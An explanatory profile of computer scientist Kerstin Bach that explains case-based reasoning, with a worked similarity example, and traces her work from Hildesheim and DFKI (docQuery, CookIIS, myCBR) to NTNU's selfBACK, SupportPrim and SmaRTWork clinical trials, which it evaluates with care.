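# Kerstin Bach: from case-based reasoning research to professor at NTNU

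## Who is Kerstin Bach, and what is case-based reasoning?

Kerstin Bach is a computer scientist and a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, where she also directs the Norwegian Open AI Lab, a research hub that is not part of the company OpenAI. She studied at the University of Hildesheim in Germany and earned her doctorate there with a 2012 thesis on acquiring knowledge for case-based reasoning systems. NTNU's *Kerstin Bach* page still lists case-based reasoning among her main research interests, and several of her health projects use it, including selfBACK, an app for people with low back pain.

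Case-based reasoning (CBR) solves a new problem by finding similar past problems and adapting their solutions. A case is a stored record of a past problem and its solution, and sometimes its outcome. The case base is the collection of cases that a CBR system searches. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers another he treated two weeks earlier, and uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to decide what to do now. They add that important symptoms must prompt the memory, not something like the patient's hair colour. Much CBR research, including Bach's, concerns how to make a computer distinguish important similarities from irrelevant ones.

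In 2009, about two years into her doctoral studies, Bach published a short introduction to the field, *Case-Based Reasoning*, with Ralph Bergmann, Klaus-Dieter Althoff, Mirjam Minor and Meike Reichle. It describes a core assumption of the method, that similar problems have similar solutions. This does not always hold, since two chess positions can differ by a single pawn and call for quite different moves. But *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) cites a proof that the assumption holds on average in simple settings, and reports that experience supports it in many real ones.

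The 2009 introduction deals mainly with structural CBR, the most common form, in which every case uses the same set of attributes, such as a patient's age and pain score. Other systems store cases as free text or as lists of questions that vary from case to case.

### The cycle

Aamodt and Plaza wrote the standard description of what a CBR system does: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Agnar Aamodt worked in Trondheim, and Bach later wrote papers with him there.

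Retrieval starts with the new problem, which CBR researchers call the query. The system compares the query with the cases in the case base and selects the most similar one or few. This is a k-nearest-neighbour search, where k is the number of cases wanted. Comparing the query with every stored case guarantees the best matches, but the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of cases. Developers of large systems therefore often group similar cases beforehand, so that the search can skip groups unlikely to contain a good match.

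In the reuse step, the system turns the old solution into a proposal for the new problem. If the task is to sort problems into a few classes, the case base probably holds examples of every class, and the old solution can be reused unchanged. Plans and technical configurations are harder because the possible solutions far outnumber the stored ones. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe how CHEF, a menu-planning program of the 1980s, handled a request for chicken and snow peas when its nearest recipe was for beef and broccoli. It swapped the ingredients and then added a step for skinning the chicken. Bergmann and colleagues call this transformational adaptation, in which rules connect a difference between two problems to a change in the solution. Generative adaptation instead replays the reasoning that led to the old solution, and it requires a complete problem solver that could work without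 any cases.

Revision checks whether the proposed solution works. A domain expert may correct it, or a clinician may record whether the patient improved. The system then learns by retaining the result as a new case. Aamodt and Plaza point out that keeping a concrete experience is usually easier than generalising from it, and that the new case is available for the next problem. Failures are also worth keeping, along with the reasons for them, so that the system does not repeat them.

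### Where the knowledge sits

All four steps use knowledge that somebody has to supply. The 2009 introduction sorts this knowledge into four "containers", following Michael Richter, whose group at Kaiserslautern did some of the earliest European work on CBR. The vocabulary defines the attributes that can be recorded about a problem, along with their types and permitted values. A clinic whose vocabulary has no attribute for sleep can't match patients on sleep, however many patients it has treated. The case base holds the recorded experience. Similarity measures determine which old cases count as close to a query, and adaptation knowledge, often expressed as rules, determines how to alter their solutions.

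The containers depend on each other. If sleep is added to the vocabulary, somebody has to decide how similar five hours and seven hours are, how much sleep should count relative to pain, and what to do about old cases in which nobody asked about sleep.

Early CBR programs usually used a standard distance formula as their similarity measure. Bergmann and colleagues reject this because they think the measure encodes important knowledge about the domain, which developers have to model as deliberately as the rest.

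### How a system measures similarity

A similarity measure takes two problem descriptions and returns a number from 0 to 1, with higher numbers for closer matches. Developers commonly build it by what Richter called the local-global principle. A local similarity scores how alike two cases are on one attribute. The global similarity combines the local scores into an overall figure, usually as a weighted sum:

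sim(q,c) = Σ wᵢ·simᵢ(qᵢ,cᵢ), where the weights wᵢ sum to 1

Here q is the query, c is a stored case, qᵢ and cᵢ are their values for attribute i, simᵢ is the local similarity for that attribute, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight.

An invented example shows what the weights do. A physiotherapist sees a new patient aged 50 who rates her pain at 6 out of 10. The case base holds two earlier patients, case A (pain 7, age 44) and case B (pain 3, age 50). The local similarity between two values is 1 minus their difference as a fraction of the attribute's range, which is 10 points for pain and 60 years for age.

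| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Local similarity, pain | 1 − 1/10 = 0.90 | 1 − 3/10 = 0.70 |
| Local similarity, age | 1 − 6/60 = 0.90 | 1 − 0/60 = 1.00 |
| Global similarity, weights 0.7 for pain and 0.3 for age | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Global similarity, weights 0.3 for pain and 0.7 for age | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The system retrieves A when most of the weight is on pain, and B when the weights are reversed. Case A scores 0.90 whatever the weights because it is equally close on both attributes, and B scores higher once the weight on pain drops below one third. If A recovered with strength training and B with advice to keep walking, changing the weights would change the new patient's recommendation even though the facts about the three patients stayed the same.

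Bergmann and colleagues suggest choosing weights that rank the old cases by how useful their solutions would be for the new problem. Beyond that order, the exact scores seldom matter. So if pain predicts better than age which treatment will help, pain should weigh more. Whether it does is a fact about back pain that can't be derived from the formula. The local measures involve similar choices. Dividing by 60 makes a gap of six years count as much as one point of pain, and a clinician might well object to that.

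A domain expert can set these numbers by hand, or developers can try to get them from data. In *Similarity Measure Development for Case-Based Reasoning*, Verma, Bach and Mork (2019) used data to set local similarities, fitting curves to the spread of each numerical attribute to get a good starting range. In *Learning similarity measures from data*, Mathisen, Aamodt and colleagues, including Bach (2020), went further by using machine learning to construct the measure. They evaluated two new designs on 14 datasets.

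### The retrieved case as an explanation

Because a CBR system uses particular cases, it can show them to the user. In the invented example, the physiotherapist could look at case A, see a patient of 44 with slightly worse pain, and judge whether the comparison is fair. *Acceptance and use of a clinical decision support system* (Granviken, Meisingset and colleagues, 2023) describes a real system in Bach's field that works much like this. The system is for muscle and joint pain, and its case base held 105 patients. It finds the three most similar earlier patients who had good outcomes, and the physiotherapist goes through the display with the new patient.

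Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which precedents often convinced people better than other forms of explanation. They also report that David McSherry, a co-author of their review, had argued that a precedent alone is less informative to users than one might expect and should come with the points for and against the proposed solution. Another group found that the nearest case is often not the most persuasive one. For example, a rule of thumb might be that patients with severe pain should see a specialist. For a patient with pain 6, an earlier patient who needed the specialist at pain 5 is a stronger argument than one who needed the specialist at pain 6, because the patient with pain 5 was closer to the borderline and still needed the specialist.

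The similarity score alone explains even less. Bach and Mork (2021), in *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, showed this with a public dataset on 768 women of Pima heritage, some of whom had diabetes. For one query, the second and third most similar cases had close scores, 0.62 and 0.60, for different reasons. The second scored as it did mostly because its glucose level matched the query, while the third matched less well on glucose and better on body mass index. Bach and Mork propose drawing three charts for each retrieved case, showing the local similarities, the weights, and the product of the two. An expert who thinks glucose should dominate can then see where the measure differs from that view and have it corrected. Bach and Mork demonstrated the charts but did not test whether experts build better measures with them.

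### What the method needs, and where it is weak

A model trained only on data, such as an ordinary neural network, learns from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Training adjusts its internal numbers, so nobody has to specify how much age matters relative to pain. A CBR system of the kind described here needs people to specify such things. They must define a vocabulary, a local similarity measure for each attribute, weights and, where old solutions need changing, adaptation rules. The system also has to keep its cases for as long as it runs, whereas a neural network can discard its examples after training. But it can start with a small collection of cases, add a new one without retraining, and show which past case its advice is based on. The two approaches overlap, as the work on learned similarity measures shows.

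Case-based reasoning looks most useful where general rules work poorly. In *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders*, Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024) argue that this is true of muscle and joint pain, because patients differ so much that treatment guidelines are hard to apply to individuals. They suggest that the records of similar patients might offer guidance instead, but only trials with patients can show whether they do.

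A drawback of CBR is the work needed to build the knowledge. For *Challenges and Support Potentials in the Development of Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, Grewenig, Zeyen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 members of the CBR research community how hard each development task is for domain experts with no training in knowledge engineering. They rated capturing adaptation knowledge hardest, with 77% placing it in the top two of five grades of difficulty, followed by designing similarity measures and weights, at 68%. The sample is small and consists mostly of academics, who were estimating other people's difficulties. The experiences of those who had built systems with domain experts only partly matched the ratings. Three of them mentioned trouble explaining CBR and its notion of similarity, as the ratings would suggest. But their most common complaint, with six mentions, was the search for a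 common vocabulary, even though the respondents as a whole had rated defining a case structure among the least difficult tasks.

Large language models may take over some of this work. In *LLsiM*, Lenz, Hoffmann and Bergmann (2025) propose using them to assess similarity, because defining measures by hand requires deep knowledge of the domain. In *Case-Based Reasoning Meets Large Language Models*, Bach, Bergmann and colleagues (2025) see benefits in both directions, since a store of real cases could ease language models' problems with accuracy, explainability and limited memory.

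Another weakness is coverage. A search for the nearest case always finds one, even when no patient in the case base closely resembles the new one, unless the developers set a minimum score. Collecting more cases helps, but with diminishing returns, because later cases tend to repeat earlier ones and each addition slows retrieval a little. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe a critical size beyond which another case adds more search time than it saves in adaptation. Deleting cases at random is risky because a deleted case may be the only one that could have solved a certain kind of problem. Researchers have therefore devised ways to estimate what each case contributes before deleting it.

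Adaptation is the hardest part. The system may be unable to adapt the most similar case because it lacks the necessary rules, and writing such rules is slow. Bergmann and colleagues observed in 2009 that most practical applications avoided extensive adaptation for this reason. A system that cannot alter old solutions relies more on retrieval, so its case base must already contain a suitable solution. In 2026, Grewenig and colleagues found that the common CBR software tools still gave developers less help with adaptation than with other tasks.

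## What did she work on before she joined NTNU?

Before she joined NTNU, Bach worked mostly on getting knowledge into case-based reasoning (CBR) systems. According to the University of Hildesheim, she began studying information management and information technology there in 2001, focusing on operations research and knowledge-based systems. She received her bachelor's degree in August 2004 and her master's in April 2007, the same month she started a doctoral post in Klaus-Dieter Althoff's Intelligent Information Systems Lab.

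Althoff and Alexandre Hanft supervised her master's thesis, *Domänenmodellierung im Textuellen Fallbasierten Schließen* ("Domain modelling in textual case-based reasoning"). Textual CBR uses cases written as free text, such as product descriptions or answers to frequently asked questions. A textual CBR system can only compare words that are in its vocabulary, and many of the words used in a new subject are missing from it. Bach built a tool that helps a developer extend the vocabulary from existing sources, including GermaNet, a database that groups German words by meaning, and eCl@ss, a product classification that supplied technical terms. She wanted to automate enough of this work that a person would have to model only the words specific to the new field.

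In the introduction to her thesis, Bach writes that people now know expert systems cannot replace human experts, as developers in the 1980s had hoped they would. She thought a system could still record what some employees had learned and offer it to others when they needed it.

### docQuery and SEASALT

Five months into her doctorate, Bach (2007) outlined a medical information system for travellers in *docQuery*. The lab developed the system with the German Aerospace Center and mediScon worldwide, an online provider of travel-medicine information. Meike Reichle co-wrote many of the papers about it.

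Travel medicine draws on several fields because a traveller may need to know which diseases occur in a region, how to prevent them and what to do after falling ill. Bach, Reichle and Althoff (2010) gave each field its own case base and combined their results into an information leaflet.

docQuery is built on the SEASALT architecture, short for Sharing Experience using an Agent-based System Architecture LayouT. In *The SEASALT Architecture and its Realization within the docQuery Project*, Reichle, Bach and Althoff (2009) present the architecture as independent of any one application. It draws on a web community whose members discuss their experiences. Software extracts the relevant information from their texts and structures it for a case base. Each subtask has a topic agent, a program that answers questions on that subtask alone.

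A coordination agent queries the topic agents and combines their answers. The order of the queries matters because one answer can determine the next question. For example, the system needs a list of the diseases in a region before it can look up each one. The coordination agent also uses CBR to order the queries, drawing on the query paths of earlier requests.

With separate case bases, each field can have the attributes that suit it, and a specialist can maintain one field without changing the others. But somebody has to model how the fields relate, and an error in an early answer affects every later query that depends on it.

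In *Developing Case-Based Reasoning Applications Using myCBR 3*, Bach and Althoff (2012) counted the requests that docQuery needed to collect disease information for 214 countries. The topic agents took 767 requests, or three to four per country, while a conventional database would have taken 1,974, or five to 14 per country. A region usually has one to seven relevant diseases, and a single CBR query can cover them all, while the database figure assumes a separate request for each disease. Since database queries can also list several values at once, CBR's real advantage may have been smaller. The comparison did not measure the quality of the medical advice. At that point docQuery held 1,061 cases, but its web and mobile interfaces were still in development.

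### The doctoral thesis

Bach completed her doctoral thesis, *Knowledge Acquisition for Case-Based Reasoning Systems*, in 2012, and it was published as a 223-page book in December 2013. People share a great deal of experience online, but in a form that CBR systems cannot use directly. The thesis presents the complete SEASALT architecture to address this problem. According to the abstract, Bach developed ways of acquiring knowledge for three tasks: dividing a subject into modules, building the knowledge for each module, and composing an answer from several modules. She demonstrated them in travel medicine.

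The thesis therefore contributed an architecture, a set of methods and a worked application. Its abstract gives no measurements, but papers Bach published during her doctorate describe individual methods and some tests.

One of these methods turns a list of words into a similarity measure. The developer arranges the words in a taxonomy, a tree that runs from general terms to specific ones, or builds the tree from public data sources such as DBpedia. Bach and Althoff give each level of the tree a default similarity:

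simᵢ = 1 − 1/2ⁱ, where i is the number of levels below the root

Two words get the similarity value of the lowest category that contains both. Suppose the root is "ingredient", the next level includes "vegetable", and the level below that includes "cabbage family". The lowest category that contains both broccoli and cauliflower is "cabbage family", so they score 0.75. For broccoli and carrots it is "vegetable", which gives 0.5, and for broccoli and beef it is the root, which gives 0.

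This saves a lot of work, because a table of similarities for 100 words has 4,950 pairs to fill in, whereas a taxonomy only requires somebody to place each word in the tree. But the scores depend on how finely the developer has divided each branch. Two cheeses may score higher than two fish just because the tree has more levels for cheese, so an expert still has to check the result.

Bach and Althoff also tested two programs that fill a case base from text: SCOOBIE, developed at DFKI, and ANNIE, part of the GATE toolkit for text processing. With 1,000 recipes and a vocabulary of 1,482 values, SCOOBIE took 248 seconds and ANNIE took 41. Both extracted information of about the same quality.

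Others at Hildesheim and DFKI continued to use SEASALT. *Case-Based Decision Support on Diagnosis and Maintenance in the Aircraft Domain* describes an aircraft diagnosis system that Reuss and Althoff based on it with Henkel, who worked at Airbus.

### CookIIS

The recipes in that test came from work on CookIIS, a recipe adviser that the Hildesheim group had been developing since 2007. The University of Hildesheim's list of Bach's publications includes a paper on CookIIS that she wrote with Hanft, Norman Ihle, Régis Newo and Jens Mänz for the Computer Cooking Contest workshop in Trier in September 2008. A 2009 follow-up describes their entry in the first contest.

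A user tells CookIIS which ingredients to include and which to avoid because of an allergy or a diet. The version that Bach and Althoff described in 2012 had 1,489 recipes and 178 completion rules, which fill in information that is implicit in a recipe or query. For example, a rule might infer the type of meal from the ingredients and preparation method. The system applies these rules to every recipe when it loads the case base and to each query before it searches.

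If a good match contains an unwanted ingredient, CookIIS tries to replace it. To replace broccoli, for example, the program finds its parent category in the taxonomy and collects the other members of that category. It removes entries that are only categories, such as "cabbage family", and then any ingredients that conflict with the user's preferences. It then picks the remaining ingredient most similar to broccoli. With the default scores, all ingredients directly under the same parent are equally similar, so the program can only distinguish between them if someone has recorded finer differences.

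Adaptation takes time, so CookIIS adapts only the best five, ten or 20 matches. The 2012 version also collected users' feedback and added new recipes semi-automatically, so it covered all four steps of the CBR cycle.

### Machine diagnosis from service reports

Bach also worked in DFKI's CBR competence centre in Kaiserslautern. There she applied similar methods to customer-support records about vehicle faults, collected over roughly five years for quality assurance. *A Case-Based Reasoning Approach for Providing Machine Diagnosis from Service Reports* (2011), which she wrote with Althoff, Newo and Armin Stahl, describes the project.

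When technicians in the field could not repair a machine, they discussed the fault with an analyst in customer support. They usually found a solution, but nobody highlighted it or recorded it in a standard form. The company also had carefully written repair guides, and the team had to decide which source to use.

They chose the discussions. The guides were of high quality, but they covered only some problems, took a long time to produce and had not been verified in the field. The discussions recorded real faults and what had finally solved them, but their detail varied between technicians, and they never included problems that a technician solved on the first visit.

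To build the vocabulary, the team first ran a program that split the texts into words, removed common ones such as "the", and reduced the rest to their stems. They sorted the resulting terms into classes and reviewed them with machine experts, who checked for gaps and errors, identified synonyms and explained how terms were related. The team then turned the classes into attributes and tested them on examples with the experts.

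The finished case format covered the machine, its use and surroundings, and the fault. Four attributes held trouble codes, one for each of four control units, each with 63 to 98 possible values. Because these were separate, the team could give each its own similarity measure. They usually began with a taxonomy and switched to a table when terms in different branches turned out to be related.

Bach, Sauer and colleagues (2014) report in *Knowledge modelling with the open source tool myCBR* that the vocabulary and case formats were ready for a prototype after four sessions with the experts. They say it helped that the experts could see the similarity measures on screen and adjust the weights. Later the experts began to examine the models on their own. This is encouraging given the complaints about vocabulary in the 2026 survey, though it is the developers' account of a single project.

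### myCBR

The software the experts saw was myCBR, an open-source tool for building CBR systems. Bach helped develop it but did not start it. Stahl and Roth-Berghofer, who both worked at DFKI at the time, had presented an earlier version in *Rapid Prototyping of CBR Applications with the Open Source Tool myCBR* (2008). Bach and Althoff's 2012 paper introduces version 3, which the team had rewritten as a standalone program.

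It has two main parts. Developers use the graphical workbench to define attributes and similarity measures and try out searches. The software development kit lets other programs use the finished model. One attribute can have several similarity measures, and an application can switch between them as it runs, for example to suit different types of user.

Bach and Althoff describe seven applications. Bachelor's and master's students built about half of them. In the table, "values" means the terms the vocabulary allows for non-numerical attributes.

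| Application | Purpose | Attributes | Values | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CookIIS | Recipe advice | 21 | 1,482 | 1,489 |
| EatSmart | Recipes for a particular diet | 13 | 1,323 | 272 |
| myCamera | Choosing a digital camera | 15 | 38 | 624 |
| FinancialDS | Matching customers with financing offers | 21 | 140 | 70 |
| PC-Config | Configuring a computer | 45 | 116 | 488 |
| Service Cases | Machine diagnosis | 31 | 445 | 924 |
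| docQuery | Travel medicine | 65 | 1,081 | 1,061 |

CookIIS was the only one with adaptation rules. PC-Config used fixed constraints instead. It chose a main board first and then searched for compatible parts, trying the second or third best match if the best did not fit. The other five relied on finding a suitable case, which matches what Bach and her co-authors observed about practical CBR systems in 2009.

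Some of the projects also used one kind of knowledge to make up for a lack of another. The developers of FinancialDS had little expert advice on similarity, so they used company guidelines to create cases that covered the likely requests well. Bach, Sauer and colleagues describe a system for advising on gold ore processing in their 2014 paper. The system had only 25 cases, so its developers put as much expertise as they could into the similarity measures. For instance, they could include the fact that ore needs no further treatment if its gold grains are larger than 15 micrometres.

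The same paper describes an adviser for audio engineers, who are more likely to ask for "a touch" more of some quality than for 17% more. Its developers compared a taxonomy of words for sound with a full table of similarities. The two performed about equally well, but the engineers found it easier to express their knowledge as a taxonomy.

### The move to Trondheim

Bach's papers from 2011 and September 2012 list both the University of Hildesheim and DFKI as her affiliations. By August 2014 she was at Verdande Technology, a company in Trondheim that the 2014 myCBR paper lists as her affiliation. No source gives the exact dates of her work at DFKI or her start date at Verdande.

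Verdande sold DrillEdge, a system that monitors the drilling of oil wells. *A Real-Time Decision Support System for High Cost Oil-Well Drilling Operations*, by Gundersen, Sørmo and colleagues, describes how it applies CBR to live data to predict problems and advise on how to limit them. The company had links with NTNU. DrillEdge was based on an academic system called Creek, and two of the four people who wrote the paper, including Agnar Aamodt, worked at the university.

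NTNU's *Pinar Øztürk* page lists a 2014 paper on DrillEdge by Bach, Odd Erik Gundersen, Christian Knappskog and Øztürk, a professor at NTNU. It is also about acquiring knowledge, but from measurements instead of text. Experts had been creating DrillEdge's cases by manually picking out stretches of drilling data that preceded a problem. Bach and her co-authors used clustering, which groups similar data without labelled examples, to find such stretches automatically. They concluded that software could take over part of the experts' work.

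Bach had moved to NTNU by August 2016, when Goel, Díaz-Agudo and Roth-Berghofer (2016) listed her there in the proceedings of that year's international CBR conference. NTNU's list of her publications has nothing between her 2012 thesis and a 2016 paper on selfBACK, which she wrote with Aamodt, Gundersen and others. She therefore joined between August 2014 and August 2016. The exact date is undocumented, as is whether she came directly from Verdande.

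## What has her research at NTNU produced?

Much of Bach's health research at NTNU grew out of selfBACK, an EU-funded project on low back pain. NTNU lists her as project manager from 2016 to 2021. The project produced a smartphone app that uses CBR to give people weekly advice on managing their pain. In one randomised controlled trial, which assigned people to treatments by chance, the app reduced disability slightly. A second trial, with patients referred to a hospital clinic, found no clear benefit, and neither did a trial of a related system for physiotherapists.

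Bach's main partner was Paul Jarle Mork of NTNU's Department of Public Health and Nursing. Mork and Bach (2018) explain in *A Decision Support System to Enhance Self-Management of Low Back Pain* that most patients who see a doctor or therapist about low back pain have pain with no identifiable physical cause. The core of their treatment is exercise, physical activity and education, which most people find hard to keep up without feedback.

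### How selfBACK builds a weekly plan

Bach, Szczepanski and colleagues (2016) presented the system's design in *Case Representation and Similarity Assessment in the selfBACK Decision Support System*. Four of the five researchers, including Agnar Aamodt, worked in computer science, and Mork worked in public health.

A selfBACK case combines a description of one participant with the plan that person followed and how well it worked. The description draws on a long questionnaire at the start, a short weekly report, and step counts from a wristband or phone. In SmaRTWork, a later version of the app, the weekly reports cover pain, function, sleep, stress, fear of movement, confidence in coping, beliefs about health, barriers to activity, work ability and sick leave, according to *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based self-management intervention to support sick-listed individuals*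 (Aasdahl, Bach and colleagues, 2026). The app asks each participant only the questions relevant to them.

To make a plan, the system finds the most similar earlier participants who did well and reuses what worked for them. Someone who sleeps badly and fears that exercise will make the pain worse should get a plan that suited people with the same difficulties. The person's next report updates their description, so the system searches again and may find different cases.

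The plan sets a daily step goal, selects strength and flexibility exercises, and schedules a short educational message for each day. Participants can also use mindfulness recordings, sleep reminders and pain-relief exercises whenever they like. The app awards badges and sends encouraging notifications.

The three main components come from clinical guidelines rather than from similar cases. In SmaRTWork, the app suggests gradually increasing steps after a participant reaches the previous week's goal, which requires only a simple rule.

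NTNU lists a 2017 paper by Tale Prestmo, Bach, Aamodt and Mork on adapting exercise plans with a method inspired by evolution, to make the plans more varied.

### Did the app help people with back pain?

Sandal, Bach and colleagues tested the selfBACK app with 461 adults in Denmark and Norway who had sought care for low back pain, and published the trial in *JAMA Internal Medicine* as *Effectiveness of App-Delivered, Tailored Self-management Support for Adults* (2021). They randomly assigned 232 to the app plus usual care and 229 to usual care alone. They measured disability with the Roland-Morris questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 24, with higher scores for greater disability. Participants needed a score of at least 6 to join, and the average at the start was 10.4.

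After three months, the app group scored 0.79 points lower than the control group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.06 to 1.51 points lower. The app therefore probably helped a little. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 2 points, and according to the studies they cite, a meaningful change is 2 to 4 points. Even the largest effect in the interval is smaller than either threshold. Sandal and colleagues call the clinical significance uncertain.

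The same scores make the app look better when we count the people who improved by at least 4 points. In the app group, 52% did, compared with 39% of the control group. The researchers estimate that about seven people would have to use the app for one more to improve that much (confidence interval 4 to 24). But the average improvements were 3.7 and 3.0 points, so many participants were close to the 4-point threshold, and a small change could move them across it.

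The difference in disability persisted at nine months (0.88 points, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 1.64). The app group also reported slightly less pain and more confidence in coping with it. However, the groups did not differ in physical activity, one of the main things the app was meant to increase, or in quality of life at three months. Nobody reported any harm.

All participants knew which group they were in and rated their own disability. People given a new app may give more favourable answers, so the true effect could be even smaller. The wristband may also have helped some participants regardless of the app's advice.

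The second trial recruited patients from the waiting list of a back, neck and shoulder clinic at St Olav's Hospital in Trondheim. Marcuzzi, Nordstoga and colleagues (2023), including Bach and Mork, reported it in *JAMA Network Open* as *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Self-Management App on Musculoskeletal Health*. They randomly divided 294 patients with neck or low back pain into three groups. The first, with 99 patients, received the app and usual care. Another 98 patients received usual care and access to e-Help, a website with the same kinds of exercises and education but not tailored to the individual. The remaining 97 received only usual care.

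The main outcome was a musculoskeletal health score from 0 to 56, with higher scores for better health. At three months, the app group scored 0.62 points higher than the usual-care group (95% confidence interval −1.66 to 2.90) and 1.08 points higher than the e-Help group (−1.24 to 3.41). Neither difference was statistically significant. Both intervals exclude the 4-point benefit that the trial was designed to detect, so the app is unlikely to have had an average effect of that size in these patients.

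One possible reason is that 29 of the 99 people in the app group never opened the app. In the first trial, a research assistant helped participants install it in person, while patients in the second trial received a link by text message. But when Marcuzzi and colleagues analysed only the people who had used what they were given, the results did not support this explanation.

They also suggest that patients referred to specialists may have more complicated problems, which could make self-management harder. *The Role of Pain Duration and Pain Intensity on the Effectiveness of App-Delivered Self-Management for Low Back Pain*, a further analysis of the first trial, offers little support for this idea. The duration and intensity of participants' pain had no major influence on how much the app helped. But problems can be complicated in other ways, so the explanation remains possible.

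### What did case-based reasoning contribute?

The first selfBACK trial compared the whole package of exercises, education, step counter, reminders and tailoring with usual care, so it can't show how much of the small benefit came from CBR. To find out, researchers would have to give another group the same app with plans chosen in some other way, for example by fixed rules from treatment guidelines.

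The comparison with e-Help comes closest to such a test because the website's content imitated the app's. But e-Help had no weekly plans, badges or push notifications, so even a clear advantage for the app could have come from those features.

At six months, the app group reported less back-related disability and more confidence in coping than the e-Help group. This is weak evidence for tailoring, because the app group was no better than the usual-care group on any secondary outcome at that point, and the e-Help group had the worst average on both measures. Only 59% of participants completed the main questionnaire at six months, and the researchers compared the groups on many outcomes, which makes chance differences more likely.

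The physiotherapists' system with 105 stored patients came from the SupportPrim project. Unlike selfBACK, it left the choice of treatment to the therapist. In *Case Representation and Similarity Modeling for Non-Specific Musculoskeletal Disorders* (2019), Amar Deep Jaiswal, Bach, Ingebrigt Meisingset and Ottar Vasseljen explain that they chose CBR because health professionals in this field already work from experience.

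The finished system compared patients on 29 weighted attributes. The developers set the weights by how much each attribute mattered for a patient's prospects and for the choice of treatment. They based the similarity scores for each attribute on expert knowledge and the smallest differences that matter clinically, which a physiotherapist can judge.

*Personalised decision support in the management of patients with musculoskeletal pain* (Granviken, Meisingset et al., 2024, published in *Pain*) reports a cluster randomised trial of the system. The researchers randomised 44 physiotherapists instead of individual patients, which stops therapists from applying what they learn from the system to patients in the control group. The trial included 724 patients with neck, shoulder, back, hip, knee or complex pain. The therapists of 358 patients used the system alongside usual care, and the other 366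 patients received usual care alone.

One of the two main outcomes at 12 weeks was overall improvement, which 55.4% of patients in the system group reported, against 54.8% in the control group. The odds ratio was 1.18, where 1 means no difference. Its confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 2.78, a range that includes both a considerable benefit and a considerable harm.

The control group did better on the second outcome, everyday function. In that group, 70.3% of patients reported clinically important improvements, compared with 59.7% in the system group (odds ratio 0.41, confidence interval 0.20 to 0.85). The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the 15% the researchers had specified in advance. They had predicted in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Optimizing management of musculoskeletal pain disorders in primary physiotherapy care*, that the system would improve both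 outcomes.

It is hard to see why showing therapists similar patients would make function worse. With only 44 therapists, chance differences in their skill or their patients could have influenced the result. PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials, gives this one 5 out of 10, deducting points for lack of concealed allocation and inadequate follow-up, among other things. These weaknesses make the trial less conclusive, but they aren't evidence that the system works.

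In earlier interviews, patients and physiotherapists said the system was acceptable and usable, but it did not seem to change the therapists' reasoning or choice of treatment much. If so, the trial did little to test whether following advice based on similar patients would help.

The case base was also small, and it did not grow during the trial because the system's learning function was inactive. Granviken (2024) and four co-authors, including Bach, had found that a case base of 486 patients returned slightly closer matches. However, closer matches do not necessarily lead to better advice.

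The stored cases also may not show what made the patients improve, and a larger case base would not solve this problem. All 105 patients in the case base had good outcomes, but more than half of the trial's control group also reported improvement without the system. Some of the 105 would presumably have recovered under a different treatment too.

The project also planned a trial with 44 general practitioners and 748 patients, and *SupportPrim* (Lervik, Vasseljen and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. NTNU's list of Bach's publications includes this protocol but no results from the trial.

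### The trial for people on sick leave

SmaRTWork adapts selfBACK for people on sick leave with back, neck or widespread pain. The team rebuilt the software and added educational material on topics such as staying in contact with the workplace, handling conflicts there and planning a return.

The protocol, published in *BMJ Open* on 18 August 2026, describes a randomised trial with 298 people aged 20 to 59 who have been on sick leave for less than 12 weeks. Half will receive the SmaRTWork intervention as well as usual care, and the rest will receive only usual care. The main outcome is the time until a participant has gone a full month without medical benefits, measured over 12 months.

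There are no results yet. The researchers expected to start recruiting in autumn 2026 and will analyse the main outcome only after the last participant has completed 12 months. Results are therefore unlikely before late 2027, the year NTNU's page says the project ends.

Unlike in the earlier trials, the main outcome in this trial comes from national benefit records, so it does not depend on participants' own ratings or on whether they return a questionnaire. But this trial will not isolate the effect of CBR either. Some people in the app group can also get early contact with a caseworker at Nav, the Norwegian labour and welfare service, if they report difficulties such as a workplace conflict or money problems. Any benefit may therefore be partly due to the caseworkers.

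### Learning similarity from data

At Hildesheim, Bach mostly worked on getting similarity knowledge from experts and texts. At NTNU, she and her doctoral-level collaborators tried to get more of this knowledge from data. After their paper on learned similarity measures, Bjørn Magnus Mathisen, Bach and Aamodt applied a related method to fish farming. The method used siamese networks, in which two copies of the same network each process one case so that the system can compare the results.

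In *Using Automated Feature Selection for Building Case-Based Reasoning Systems* (2021), Deepika Verma, Bach and Mork used data from selfBACK to study the earlier decision of which attributes a case should contain. They trained models with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Each attribute gets a score for how much it contributes to a model's predictions. They explored using these scores to select attributes, which could save experts some work.

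Jaiswal and Bach published a paper in 2019 on setting the weights in the global similarity formula from data. A 2024 paper by Stuart Gallina Ottersen and Bach covers adjusting global similarity measures automatically in CBR systems that learn.

The weights can't be chosen from data alone. Suppose people with long-lasting pain recover more slowly whatever treatment they receive. Duration would then be a good predictor of recovery, but it would not help a physiotherapist choose between exercise and rest. A measure trained to predict outcomes could still give it a large weight, so it was sensible for the SupportPrim developers to consider treatment choice as well as prognosis.

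### Explaining other models

Bach also uses cases to explain models that do not use CBR. Much of this work is with Betül Bayrak, who also publishes as Bayrak-Çik. In 2023 they presented a "twin" system, which pairs a model that is hard to interpret with a CBR system that explains its outputs. The explanations use cases that resemble the query, including supportive cases, which have the same outcome, and contrastive cases, which have a different one.

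A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, a model might predict that a patient will not recover within three months, but predict recovery if the patient slept seven hours a night instead of five. PertCF, which Bayrak and Bach also introduced in 2023, generates counterfactuals by perturbing, or altering, the input to find a change that produces a different output.

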